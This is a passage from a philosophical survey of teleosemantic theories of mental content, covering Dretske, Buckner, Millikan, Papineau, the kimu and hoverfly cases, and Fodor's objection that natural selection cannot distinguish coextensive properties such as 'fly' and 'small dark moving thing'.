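In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske no longer required conditioning for content in general, only for content that helps explain what an animal does. The states of innate perceptual systems can therefore have content again, but he can no longer appeal to conditioning to rule out, for these states, the redescription that he had worried about in the bacteria.

Dretske kept conditioning for the second purpose because he distinguished two kinds of cause. When someone presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ring. The electrician's work is the structuring cause, since it explains why pressing the button rings the bell and doesn't, say, turn on a light. Suppose a bird has a state R that indicates food, and pecking when R occurs brings a reward. The rewards strengthen the connection between R and pecking. Today a fly triggers R and R triggers a peck,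 but the structuring cause is the fact that R indicated food during learning. According to Dretske, this learning gives R the function of indicating food and makes R's content relevant to explaining the peck.

It is hard to say how closely R and food must go together while the bird is learning. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, presents this as a dilemma. The dilemma draws on an ambiguity in "indication" that Godfrey-Smith (1992) examined in *Indication and adaptation*. Suppose that R occurs 100 times during learning. The bird is looking at a housefly on 80 of those occasions, another kind of fly on 10, other prey on 5, and drifting specks of dirt on 5. All 100 things are small, dark and moving.

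| Property | Probability given R |
|---|---|
| Small, dark and moving | 1.00 |
| Prey | 0.95 |
| Fly | 0.90 |
| Housefly | 0.80 |

If indication requires a probability of 1, R indicates only that something small, dark and moving is there. The content is then determinate, but the bird made no mistakes while learning, not even over the dirt. The strict standard allows errors only after learning or in new surroundings. In Dretske's example of new surroundings, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor until people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them. But learners make mistakes in the surroundings in which they learn, and Buckner objects that they seldom have perfectly reliable signals to learn from.

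If indication requires only a lower probability, the bird can be wrong about the dirt, but R now indicates all four properties to some degree. Reinforcement depends on how well each property predicts a reward, and each predicts it fairly well. One could reasonably choose "prey" because prey rewarded the bird, but this selects the content by what benefited the bird and no longer by what R indicated.

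Millikan doubts that anything has the function of indicating. Indication is a general correlation between a type of state and a type of circumstance, and one animal's visual system cannot be responsible for a general correlation. In her example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her visual system cannot have the function of ensuring that *your* visual system produces a state meaning "red" only when something red is there. She grants that perceptual systems produce states that carry information when they work properly, but she thinks this is a side effect, as thumping is for hearts. The objection applies to functions defined by general correlations, though a theory could still appeal to what causes a particular state on a particular occasion.

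### Buckner's appeal to self-correction

Dretske looked for content in a creature's past, whereas Buckner looks at where its learning is heading. His theory concerns creatures that predict what they will perceive and revise their representations when they perceive something different. On this theory, a representation's content is whatever this process reliably tends to bring it into better informational contact with over time.

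In the case of the child and the horse, COW leads her to expect mooing, but the animal neighs. Because her prediction failed, she is a little less likely to take a horse for a cow the next time she sees a large shape in a dark field. If such corrections continue, horses will set off COW less often, and it will correlate increasingly well with cows. So COW means "cow", and it already meant "cow" on the night she mistook the horse for one.

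This answers the complaint that learning has no principled end, because Buckner does not need it to end. It also gives a plausible answer to Fodor's main objection. A horse would have set off COW during the lessons, but the child would have tended to correct that response and not her response to cows. This resembles the defence that Fodor rejected, with the important difference that the correction no longer depends on a teacher's intentions.

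One might still object that predictions have content too. Buckner suggests that they could start from simpler contents already supplied by evolution or basic associative learning, but then some other theory has to explain those contents. There will also be mistakes that no learner would ever detect. If a child could never find any difference between mice and shrews, her failed predictions would not distinguish them, and it is hard to see what would make her state mean "mouse" and not "mouse or shrew".

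Loewer's objection has less force against Buckner than it had against Dretske. A child who dies young will make no more corrections, but it may still be true that her learning was tending toward cows. But this commits Buckner to something like the appeal to unlearned routes that Loewer was unsure about.

Buckner limits his theory to flexible learners and does not try to solve the problem of innate perception. He accepts that simpler systems may have other kinds of content. He counts frogs among the animals with very inflexible learning, for which he thinks modest contents based on appearance look more promising. The philosophers' frog keeps snapping at pellets without improving, so its own corrections cannot show that its state means "fly" or "food".

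## Content fixed by the systems that use a signal, from 1984

A frog that keeps snapping at pellets never corrects itself, but some of its snaps feed it. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan proposed that successes like these determine a signal's content. On her theory, a signal means whatever condition the system that uses it needed in the cases where using it succeeded. Papineau published a similar theory of beliefs and desires in the same year.

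### Producers and consumers

When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. In Millikan's terms, the splashing beaver is the signal's producer and the diving beavers are its consumers. The splash means danger because diving helps the beavers only when there is danger.

Papineau makes the same point with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler reported in 1980 that vervets run up trees on hearing one call, look up on hearing another and look down on hearing a third. Running up a tree helps a monkey escape a leopard, but Withrington notes in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that it makes the monkey easier for an eagle to catch. The call that sends vervets up trees therefore means "leopard", even if a young monkey gives it by mistake.

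Inside a single animal, the producer and consumer of a signal are usually two parts of the same nervous system. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal, and the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue consumes it. The consumer's function is to bring about some useful result, and the producer's function is to make the signal when the world is as the consumer needs it to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan held in 1989 that how an animal produces a representation is irrelevant to its content. She later relied more on the producer when replying to an objection about hoverflies.

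### Normal explanations and frog food

Millikan specifies what the consumer needs in terms of Normal conditions. A Normal explanation explains how a trait performed its function on the past occasions when it did so, and a Normal condition is one that this explanation must include. She capitalizes the N as a reminder that Normal conditions can be rare. An egg within reach is a Normal condition for a sperm's success, though hardly any sperm reach one.

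Millikan uses the least detailed Normal explanation of how frogs catch their meals, rather than a complete one, which would include everything that played a part, even gravity. Martínez quotes her 1984 definition in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*. The explanation starts from the structure of the mechanism and adds conditions that held when the mechanism performed its function. These conditions must be uniform over as many past cases as possible and, together with the laws of nature, must show without gaps how the mechanism came to perform its function. The explanation omits everything unnecessary for showing this. The content of the frog's signal then follows in four steps.

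1. The consumer is the tongue-snapping mechanism. Selection favoured such mechanisms because they got frogs fed, so that is their function.
2. Take only the past occasions on which the signal led to a snap and the snap fed the frog. Snaps at drifting debris do not count, because they did nothing to help the mechanism spread.
3. Ask what else had to be true on those occasions for the snap to feed the frog. The things the frogs swallowed were mostly dark, but their darkness did not nourish anything. What the snaps needed was frog food in the place where the tongue landed.
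4. The presence of frog food there is therefore the Normal condition for the consumer's success, and the signal means that there is frog food there.

Millikan drew this conclusion in 1991: "So the firing means frog food." On this reading, 35 of the 100 snaps imagined earlier were errors.

Millikan's theory does not require the signal to be reliable. Even if nine snaps in ten had missed, the successful ones could still have preserved the mechanism, and only they would matter to the content. Her theory therefore does not need an error-free learning period, which Dretske's seemed to require, and it applies as easily to innate signals as to learned ones.

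One might object to the third step that a pattern of light on the retina seems as necessary for the frog's meal as the food, since no frog ever caught a fly without light from the fly reaching its eye. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, answers that we should take the signal as given and ask what else explains the consumer's success. The light helps only by producing the signal, so once the signal has occurred, the food is still needed but the light is not. This is a good answer, and it excludes the retinal pattern without appealing to conditioning.

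The first step is less secure, because one can describe the consumer's function in more than one way. Artiga discusses dragonflies, assuming for simplicity that they eat only mosquitoes. He says the function of the dragonfly's motor system is to catch a mosquito and deliver it to the digestive system, and on that description the signal means "mosquito". If the function were to provide nourishment, the signal would mean "food".

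Millikan's descriptions of the frog varied in this way. In 1990 she wrote that its signal should go with the presence of "an edible bug", but a year later she described it in terms of frog food. Withrington thinks the change was a mistake, though one that her theory encourages, since bugs benefit a frog only by being nutritious. He points out that Lettvin and colleagues described the frog as being "fooled" by a bit of dangled meat. The meat is food but not a bug, so if the signal means "frog food", the frog has not been fooled.

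He finds a similar difficulty in the calls of common marmosets, which are small monkeys. They have a call that they give only when they see insects, and other marmosets that hear it search for insects. Marmosets also eat fruit, but the particular benefit they get from insects is protein. By the reasoning that changed the content of the frog's signal from "edible bug" to "frog food", the call would mean "protein-rich objects", although the biologists who studied it say that it signals insects.

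Millikan has continued to write about the example. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists "Teleosemantics and the Frogs", which *Mind & Language* published online in 2023 and in print in February 2024.

### The magnetic bacteria

Dretske could not say whether the magnetosomes of his bacteria indicate oxygen-free water or a magnetic field. On Millikan's theory, the answer is oxygen-free water. The magnetosomes produce the signal, which is the direction in which they line up. The consumer is the machinery that drives the cell along that line, and its function is to get the bacterium to water without oxygen. When swimming that way kept an ancestral bacterium alive, oxygen-free water lay in that direction. The magnetic field explains why the magnetosomes lined up as they did but, like the light on the frog's retina, it does nothing more for the consumer once the signal is there.

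The signal therefore means that oxygen-free water lies in that direction. It is false near a bar magnet and in the opposite hemisphere. In both cases nothing is wrong with the magnetosomes, and they fail only because of their surroundings. This answers Fodor's early complaint about mechanisms that are working normally.

The bacterium may not have a signal at all. Its magnets, the magnetosomes, turn the whole cell like a compass needle, so it is hard to distinguish a part that sends a message from a part that acts on it. If there are no such separate parts, then on Millikan's theory the magnetosomes have no content. That would be less troubling than their having a content that nobody could determine.

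### Papineau on desires and beliefs

Papineau's theory applies primarily to whole desires and beliefs, and he explains desires first. In his 1993 wording, a desire's satisfaction condition is "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". If selection favoured the ability to form a type of desire because desires of that type led people to get food, then they are desires for food.

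According to Papineau, beliefs get their contents from the desires they work with. Suppose a desire for food, together with a certain belief, sends someone to the fridge. Going there will satisfy the desire only if there is food in the fridge, so on his view the belief represents that there is food in the fridge. The belief corresponds to the signal in Millikan's account, but the test of success is whether a desire is satisfied, not directly whether the organism survives or reproduces.

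Theories that start with desires face difficulties that frogs do not raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person may want sex without wanting babies, even if selection favoured the desire because it led to babies. Some desires, such as the desire for rain tomorrow, cannot help to bring about what is desired. A desire to smoke can lead to smoking, but that is not why anyone has the capacity for the desire. Other desires are new. Perhaps nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots as horns. If someone now wants to, the desire has no history of selection, so on these theories it should have no content when it first occurs.

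Papineau can reply that once some beliefs and desires have contents, the concepts in them get contents too, and people can recombine those concepts in new ways. "Magnolia" and "carrot" would keep their meanings in the new combinations. He would still have to explain which thoughts get their contents directly from selection and which get them by combination, and according to the Encyclopedia's entry, it is doubtful that he can draw this line in a principled way.

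A further problem is how much to include in the content of a belief. Going to the fridge will satisfy the desire for food only if there is food in it *and* the door is not stuck. Most people would say that the belief behind this action is about the food and not the door, even though success depends on both.

### Oxygen, infected flies and crows

Millikan's theory faces the same problem with the frog. An ancestral frog without oxygen to breathe, or without gravity to hold it to the ground, would have gained nothing from a fly. If content includes everything the consumer needed, the signal seems to mean "frog food in the presence of oxygen and gravity".

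Her answer is that content includes only conditions that Normally vary with the signal. On successful occasions, there is food in front of the frog when the signal occurs, and the signal changes to match when food appears in a different place. Gravity stays the same whether or not the signal occurs. Oxygen levels might vary a little from day to day, but not in step with the firing of cells in a frog's brain. The requirement excludes gravity and oxygen for a reason that isn't specific to frogs, so it does not look ad hoc.

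It helps less with an objection Hall raised in 1990. Snapping would do the frog no good if the fly were infected or a crow were close enough to eat the frog. These conditions vary, so we cannot dismiss them as constant background. The signal may then have to mean something like "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby", and one could add conditions indefinitely.

Artiga suggests that Millikan could reply that explanations usually mention causes and leave out things that might have interfered but didn't. Such an explanation would mention the nutrients that fed the frog but not the absence of a crow, which had no effect.

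The tongue mechanism's limited job also helps with the case of the crow. If a crow eats the frog just after the frog swallows a fly, the mechanism has still fed the frog. But this defence works only if we count every occasion on which the mechanism performed its function. If we count only the occasions that helped such mechanisms spread, the crow matters again, because a dead frog has no more offspring. Martínez reads the theory in something like the second way. He argues that the food cannot have been poisonous on the occasions that count, since poison would have killed the ancestor, and concludes that the content is roughly "something good for digestive systems".

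Artiga doubts that his reply goes far enough. Being nutritious, containing certain proteins, being small and being close all helped past catches to succeed, and none of them is merely the absence of interference. For example, a frog cannot swallow food that is too big for its mouth. So even after we exclude the crow, several properties of the prey may still belong in the least detailed explanation.

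Kingsbury argues in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that close attention to the details of Millikan's theory answers the usual objections about indeterminacy. Millikan herself accepts some indeterminacy. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), she grants that what selection favoured a trait for is often vague or ambiguous, but she thinks the vagueness is local and most contents are determinate "within quite closely defined limits". On this view, the frog's signal could be about something edible, even if there is no fact about exactly how edible the thing has to be.

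### The kimu and the snorf

In 1992 Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the theory gives a single answer that he thought was plainly wrong. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, but a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them.

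Pietroski describes B as meaning "red" and the kimu as liking to look at red things. On Millikan's theory, however, B's content is the condition required for the climbing to be useful, which was that the place had no snorf. Redness itself never saved a kimu, so B means "no snorf here" and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red.

Pietroski suggested a test in which someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf. The kimu will walk eagerly toward it. A kimu alive today may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one in front of it. Pietroski thought that such creatures surely know nothing about snorf.

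The flag is weaker evidence than it seems, because both accounts predict that the kimu will walk into the crowd. If B means "no snorf here", the flag causes a false B and the kimu walks in by mistake. If B means "red", the kimu walks in because it likes red. Two accounts of the toad likewise predict the same turn toward a strip of cardboard. The kimu's failure to recognise a snorf at close quarters is better evidence, but it counts against Millikan only if an animal must be able to recognise whatever it represents.

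Millikan denied this. She accepted that B represents a place with fewer snorfs, and she distinguished the property a state represents from the property that causes the state. She argued that if these had to be the same, a tortoise could not think about food, because being nutritious is invisible and cannot act on the tortoise's eyes.

Carolyn Price, who defended a related theory in 2001, gave a different reason for accepting the result. She thinks that we ascribe contents to make sense of behaviour, and that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people do climb hills to watch the sun rise. Price's account also makes the walk to the red flag harder to understand, since a creature that wants to avoid snorf is walking into a crowd of them. She has to add that, whenever something red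 is nearby, the kimu cannot tell that snorf are present.

Philosophers disagree about whether ascribing a content should make behaviour reasonable. In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte (2012) proposed testing Millikan's account of the frog empirically instead of by intuition. The Encyclopedia reports that he concluded, as Karen Neander does, that theories like Millikan's fit badly with the standard science of vision. According to that science, a visual system represents hidden features only after visible ones such as shape and movement. If the frog's signal means just "food", it represents a hidden property and none of the visible ones.

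Withrington looks to animal behaviour research for the same kind of check, and his example, unlike the kimu, is real. Spix's disc-winged bats roost in tube-shaped leaves. A bat inside a leaf calls, and the call guides other members of its group there. Roosts matter to these bats because they protect them from predators, so on a theory like Millikan's the call should mean, at least in part, "a place safe from predators". The biologists who studied the calls say they convey the roost's location. Withrington thinks a theory of content has to explain the contents that biologists actually use, and he adds that they describe frogs as recognising prey, not nutrition. His standard helps when biologists agree on a description and use it consistently. Ewert, however, used "prey" in two senses, only one of which makes a toad's turn toward cardboard a mistake.

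### What a male hoverfly detects

The dispute over male hoverflies makes the question about recognition more precise. When a shadow of a certain shape crosses the male's retina at a certain speed, a detector in his visual system fires and he darts off in a direction that depends on the shadow's speed and angle. Often enough, this brings him to a female and they mate. In 1990 Millikan described the detector's signal as representing a female hoverfly.

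Neander replied in 1995 that Millikan's theory does not allow her to stop there. Mating leaves no offspring if the female is infertile or is eaten before she can reproduce, so only the other matings explain why selection favoured the detector. By Millikan's own method, the signal should mean "fertile female who will not be eaten soon", which no biologist studying hoverflies has proposed.

Millikan answered in 2004 and again in 2009 by appealing to the signal's producer. The producer's function is to make a signal that corresponds to what it represents, and it must have some Normal way of doing this. To represent fertility, the male's visual system would have to be sensitive to natural signs of fertility, but he never encounters any. A female's shadow is no more likely than chance to belong to a fertile female.

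Martínez accepts that the male cannot tell fertile females from infertile ones, but he denies that this prevents the detector from carrying information about fertility. He says that a detector indicates Fs if P(on | F) > P(on), where "on" means that the detector fires, provided that the difference is not due to chance. This is a much weaker requirement than Dretske's probability of 1.

Suppose 100 shadows cross a male's retina. Ten belong to females, 9 of them fertile. The detector fires at all 10 females and at 5 other things.

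- P(on) = 15/100 = 0.15
- P(on | fertile female) = 9/9 = 1
- P(on | infertile female) = 1/1 = 1

The detector responds to fertile and infertile females in the same way, so it is not sensitive to fertility. But it is far more likely to fire at a fertile female than at a shadow picked at random, so by Martínez's definition it carries information about fertile females. This difference is not a coincidence, because most female hoverflies are fertile for biological reasons. He argues that the detector also satisfies Millikan's own definition of natural information, since those reasons sustain the correspondence across places and generations.

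One could object that the definition is too generous, because in this example the detector also indicates *infertile* females. But Millikan's 2004 argument also depends on comparing probabilities, and Martínez objects to her choice of comparisons. To see why, suppose that 10 of the 100 shadows belong to male hoverflies, and that these males cause 2 of the 5 false alarms.

| Among | Chance of being | Before the detector fires | After it fires |
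|---|---|---|---|
| all shadows | a hoverfly | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| hoverflies | female | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| females | fertile | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| hoverflies | a fertile female | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| all shadows | a fertile female | 0.09 | 0.60 |

Millikan relies on the top three rows, where the detector's firing makes it more likely that a shadow is a hoverfly and that a hoverfly is female, but not that a female is fertile. Martínez adds the bottom two rows, where the firing raises the chance of a fertile female. He sees no principled reason why the comparison among females should determine what information the detector carries.

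In correspondence with Martínez, Millikan suggested that she could accept "fertile female" as the content without adding further conditions, because the detector surely carries no information about whether a female is about to be eaten. But the same calculation applies if most fertile females survive long enough to reproduce and the number of predators stays fairly steady. If, say, 8 of the 9 fertile females survive, the detector fires at all 8, again giving a probability of 1 against 0.15. Martínez grants that if we keep adding conditions, we will eventually reach one that the detector does not indicate. He thinks that by then the content will be too elaborate to believe, and that there may be no single condition at which the series ends.

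Withrington applies the argument to vervets. A leopard that has just eaten and has no cubs to feed is not a threat, so running from it gains a monkey nothing. The leopard call correlates with hungry leopards as well as with leopards in general, so requiring only correlation cannot exclude hunger from the call's meaning.

Millikan could defend her choice of comparisons by requiring that a detector's firing be evidence for each condition added to the content. The firing is evidence that a hoverfly is female, but not that a female hoverfly is fertile, so "female" could be added and "fertile" could not. This rule is reasonable, and it would also exclude a leopard's hunger. But it would exclude "frog food" too, because among bugs, the frog's signal does not make it any more likely that a bug is nourishing. A poisoned fly triggers the signal just as well as a healthy one.

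The rule would also undermine "bug" as the signal's content. A pellet that looks and moves like a fly sets off the same signal, so among small dark things that move in the right way, the signal does not make it more likely that the thing is a bug. Similarly, the hoverfly's detector fires at any shadow with the right shape and speed, whether or not it comes from a female. If Millikan applied the rule consistently, she would have to base content on the visible features that set off the producer instead of on what the consumer needs.

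## Fodor's argument that selection cannot separate coextensive properties, 1990 to 2011

Teleosemantics assumes that past selection concerned some properties of the prey and not others, whether it ties content to what the consumer needs or to what sets off the producer. In *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), Jerry Fodor denied that selection can distinguish between properties that always occur together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had once worked out a teleological theory of content himself, but he gave it up years before it appeared in print. By 2010 he had extended his objection into an attack on the theory of natural selection.

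### Flies and small dark moving things

Fodor's argument about the frog goes roughly as follows.

1. According to teleosemantics, what the frog's state represents depends on the function of the mechanism behind it, and that function depends on how the mechanism helped ancestral frogs.
2. Suppose that in the ponds where frogs evolved, flies and small dark moving things were exactly the same things.
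3. Then every snap at a fly was a snap at a small dark moving thing, and every snap at a small dark moving thing was a snap at a fly.
4. Snapping at the one therefore brought in just as many meals as snapping at the other, so the two were equally adaptive.
5. If they were equally adaptive, the history of selection gives us no reason to say that the mechanism's function is to detect flies and not small dark moving things, or the reverse.
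6. So that history does not settle whether the state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing".

In Fodor's view, selection depends on how many flies a frog eats, not on "what description" it eats them under.

The argument relies on a difference between eating and believing. If a frog eats a fly, and the fly is the largest insect in the pond, then the frog eats the largest insect in the pond. Philosophers call contexts like this extensional, because the sentence stays true when we replace one description with another that fits the same thing. But someone can believe that Venus is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star, although both names refer to Venus. Contexts where the choice of description can affect whether the sentence is true are intensional (with an "s"). Fodor thought selection was extensional, like eating, and so could not explain a difference that exists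 only for states like belief.

### Selection for and selection of

According to the usual reply, the function is determinate even though the two kinds of snapping were equally adaptive. The reply relies on a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober introduced in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) and illustrated with a child's toy.

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, describes the toy again. It is a closed container divided by horizontal discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. It holds large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. When a child shakes the toy, the green balls fall to the bottom, the yellow ones stop in the middle and the red ones stay on top. The balls at the bottom are all small and all green, so there has been selection *of* small balls and *of* green balls. But they got there because they were small, so there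 has been selection *for* smallness and not for greenness.

On Sober's definition, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. To find out which of two traits is the cause, we can ask what would happen if one occurred without the other. A small red ball would still reach the bottom, but a large green one would not. Likewise, a silent heart that pumped blood would still have kept an animal alive, but a thumping heart that pumped nothing would not.

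This is a good answer to the argument as Fodor stated it. In the toy, being green goes with reaching the bottom exactly as often as being small does, but only size affects what reaches the bottom. Two properties can therefore be equally correlated with success without both causing it, and etiological functions depend on causes.

### Applying the distinction to the frog

It is less clear that Sober's distinction tells us what the frog represents. Sterelny (1990), in *The Representational Theory of Mind*, used it to argue that the frog represents flies. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, reconstructs this kind of reasoning with two imaginary ponds. In one pond, the small dark moving things are pellets, and frogs never evolve a mechanism for catching them. In the other, flies look like red triangles, and frogs evolve a mechanism that responds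 to red triangles. In both ponds, the frogs' evolution depends on where the flies are, not on what is small and dark. On this reasoning, there was selection for detecting flies.

One can repeat the argument by supposing that flies did not nourish frogs. Frogs would then have evolved to catch something that did, which suggests that there was selection for detecting food. Artiga finds this version in Millikan and in Lawrence Shapiro, although Millikan's own theory relies more on Normal conditions.

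Goode and Griffiths pointed out in 1995 that the same argument also leads from "food" to "fitness-enhancing thing" as the meaning of the frog's state. If food had done nothing for a frog's fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. Artiga adds that every representational system that evolved by selection would then represent the same thing. That is absurd, which suggests that the argument goes wrong well before it reaches fitness.

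Goode and Griffiths thought the mistake was to treat descriptions at different levels as rivals. Suppose a toy lets through only balls that reflect red light. These balls have a colour by being red, so "sorts for redness" and "sorts for having a colour" are not rival descriptions of the toy, even though Sober's test seems to favour the first because a blue ball has a colour and gets stuck. In their view, the descriptions of the frog are similarly compatible. A neuroanatomist can say that it detects moving dots, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a population geneticist that it detects things that enhance fitness. They called this "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one".

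Artiga objects that content would then depend on what a biologist wants to explain, which gives up the aim of explaining content without appealing to anyone's interests. He also rejects the comparison with colours, because nothing can be red without having a colour, but a fly can fail to be food, and a warm coat can fail to enhance a bear's fitness. He is right about this, but Goode and Griffiths's main point requires only that the prey's looks and its food value contributed at different stages of one process.

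Artiga's own diagnosis is simpler. Sober's test changes one property and keeps everything else the same, including the mechanism. We can apply this test to the toy and the pond.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The small balls are red instead of green | They still reach the bottom |
| The green balls are large instead of small | They no longer reach the bottom |
| Flies are no longer small, dark and moving | Frogs with the present mechanism starve |
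| Small dark moving things are no longer food | Frogs with the present mechanism starve |

Changing the colour of the balls makes no difference, so we can say that colour was not a cause. In the pond, the frogs die if the small dark moving things stop being food, or if their food stops being small, dark and moving. Frogs got fed because they detected small dark moving things and because those things were food. Sober's distinction separates causes from properties that merely accompany them, but here both properties are causes. The pond with the red triangles obscured this because it allowed the frogs to evolve a different mechanism.

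A defender might say that we *should* let the mechanism change and see which property it would have followed. Artiga argues that this makes content depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose flies nourish frogs because they contain certain proteins. If flies had lacked those proteins, frogs might have switched to other prey that had them, or they might have kept eating flies and adapted to the proteins flies did contain. The outcome would have depended on whether the other prey was poisonous, too fast or too big to swallow, and it is hard to believe that what a frog represents today depends on such facts.

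*Darwin and Disjunction* (Shapiro 1992) defends the evolutionary approach differently. Shapiro argues that a representational state counts as the solution to a problem posed by selection only under certain descriptions, and that branches of evolutionary theory such as foraging theory could not make their generalizations otherwise. This is a fair objection to the claim that biology is indifferent to descriptions. But a foraging theorist describes prey by its value as food, while Ewert described it by its shape and movement. If both descriptions support useful generalizations, we still need a reason to take the content from one rather than the other.

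Sober's distinction excludes properties that did nothing for the frog, such as the hairs on a fly's legs, but several candidates remain. They would remain even if these properties did not always occur together in nature. If half the small dark moving things in the pond had been inedible, selection would still have favoured the mechanism for its whole causal role, from responding to visible features to feeding the frog.

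### Properties that always go together

An experimenter can separate some properties that occur together, for example by painting a ball or muffling a heart. In 1996 Fodor turned to properties that are harder to separate. Philosophers often assume, for the sake of an example, that the laws of nature give a kidney to every creature with a heart, and vice versa. Other properties necessarily occur together. A closed figure with straight sides is triangular (has three angles) if and only if it is trilateral (has three sides). Yet we can think of a figure as having three sides without thinking about its angles. Fodor claimed that no history of selection could be fine-grained enough to explain the difference between thinking of a figure as trilateral and thinking of it as triangular.

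The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to this argument by asking whether the two properties have the same causal powers. Hearts and kidneys clearly do not. Suppose a parasite finds its hosts by sensing their heartbeat. All its hosts also have kidneys, but the kidneys do not cause the parasite's sensor to respond. Selection could therefore have favoured the sensor for responding to hearts but not for responding to kidneys, even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys.

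This deals with Fodor's example, but it does not always select one content. Suppose the parasite finds its host by the heartbeat but feeds on something that only kidneys produce. The two organs have different causal powers, and both helped the parasite's ancestors to survive. As in the frog case, a theorist who assigns content by what the consumer needs will disagree with one who assigns it by what triggers the sensor.

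On some theories, properties with exactly the same causal powers are one property. If being triangular and being trilateral are the same property, a representation that refers to one refers to the other, and there are not two properties for selection to distinguish. The difference between thinking that something is triangular and thinking that it is trilateral must then lie in how each thought represents the property. The thoughts might use two mental "words" that play different parts in reasoning, or they might be built from different simpler concepts, one of angles and the other of sides.

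That is a reasonable answer for a theory of what thoughts refer to. But a student can be sure that a figure has three sides and still wonder how many angles it has. If the two thoughts refer to the same property, something other than reference must explain why the student is not irrational. Appealing to simpler concepts may explain this, but the theorist must then explain how the concepts of a side and an angle got their contents and how they combine. The answer also depends on a disputed view of properties.

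Being triangular and being trilateral may not have the same causal powers. The frog's convexity detectors responded to a square that entered corner first but not to one that entered side first. A mechanism that counted corners might likewise respond to a triangle because of its angles and not its sides. If so, the two properties are like having a heart and having a kidney, which occur together but have different causal powers.

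More recently, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have again demanded that a theory of content explain such fine differences. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two requirements in their objection: that content can be true or false, and that it is intensional. They point out that the objection succeeds only if teleosemantics has to meet both. The requirements seem separable for simple creatures, since a frog's signal could be false without the frog having two ways of thinking about the same property. The second requirement is much harder to drop for human thought.

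### "Fly or pellet"

Fodor also worried about disjunctions that nobody would normally use to describe anything. In a pond without pellets, the only things that are "flies or pellets" are flies, so a frog that has always caught flies has also always caught flies-or-pellets. If the frog's state means "fly or pellet", the frog makes no mistake when it first swallows a pellet.

Pellets are easy to exclude, because catching one never fed a frog. The disjunctive property of being a fly-or-pellet is harder to exclude, because every fly that fed a frog had it. Only half of Sober's test can be applied. We can imagine a fly-or-pellet that is not a fly, namely a pellet, and it would be useless to the frog. But we cannot imagine a fly that is not a fly-or-pellet, just as we cannot imagine a red ball that has no colour. The comparison with colours therefore applies here, although it failed for flies and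 food.

Most people would say that flies feed frogs because they are flies, or because they are nutritious, and that "or pellet" adds nothing to the explanation. Sterelny's answer supports this. He held that such gerrymandered disjunctions raise a general puzzle about which properties are natural, not a special problem for teleosemantics. Chemists can say that something dissolved because it was salt without first explaining what is wrong with saying that it dissolved because it was "salt or sand".

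Sterelny's answer seems right, provided that what makes a property natural does not depend on how people like to classify things. Otherwise the theory would again explain content by relying on minds that already have it. But the answer helps only with gerrymandered properties, and "small dark moving thing" and "food" are both ordinary descriptions. If anything, a strict standard of naturalness would count against "food", since the things that nourish a frog, such as flies, worms and woodlice, have little in common except that frogs can live on them.

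In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober regard the word "or" as something of a distraction. "Fly or pellet" sounds absurd partly because it suggests that the frog has a concept of a pellet. The same puzzle arises without "or" if we ask why the frog's state means "fly" and not the less demanding "dark object".

They also show that selection can favour an animal that makes mistakes over one that never does. They compare two kinds of frog. The safe frog has one belief for both flies and pellets ("fly or pellet") and eats whatever causes it. The risky frog has separate beliefs for flies and pellets, sometimes confuses them, and eats only what it takes for a fly. The risky frog does better if and only if

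c × s₂ × (1 − e₂) > b × s₁ × e₁

Here b is the benefit of eating a fly and c is the harm from eating a pellet. A frog meets a fly with probability s₁ and a pellet with probability s₂. The risky frog mistakes a fly for a pellet with probability e₁ and a pellet for a fly with probability e₂.

Suppose that 100 objects include 30 flies and 20 pellets, and that the risky frog is wrong about a tenth of each. Eating a fly gains a frog 1 point and eating a pellet loses it 3. The safe frog eats all 50 and ends up with 30 − 60 = −30 points. The risky frog eats 27 flies and 2 pellets and ends up with 27 − 6 = 21. The risky frog is better off, even though it made five mistakes and the safe frog made none.

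This usefully corrects the idea that evolution should produce whichever contents are hardest to get wrong. It does not answer Fodor, because the risky frog gains its advantage by treating pellets differently from flies, whereas Fodor's frog has one state for both and snaps at both.

### The attack on natural selection

In *Against Darwinism* (2008), Fodor directed the argument against evolutionary theory. He accepted that "selection for" distinguishes between properties that always go together. But that makes it intensional, like belief, so he accused teleosemanticists of explaining one intensional notion with another. He then asked what could make it true that selection favoured frogs for catching flies rather than "ambient black nuisances".

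When two properties occur together, a human breeder's intentions settle which one she selects for. Fodor imagines Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The flowers that sell best also have the most elaborate roots, but she selects them for their price, because that is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no intentions to settle the question in this way.

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini develop this into a general argument. Both were atheists who accepted that species descend from common ancestors, but they doubted that natural selection could explain how species got their traits. Sober sets out their argument in steps, which we can apply to the heart.

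1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, certain claims about what would have happened must be true, such as that silent hearts would have spread if they pumped.
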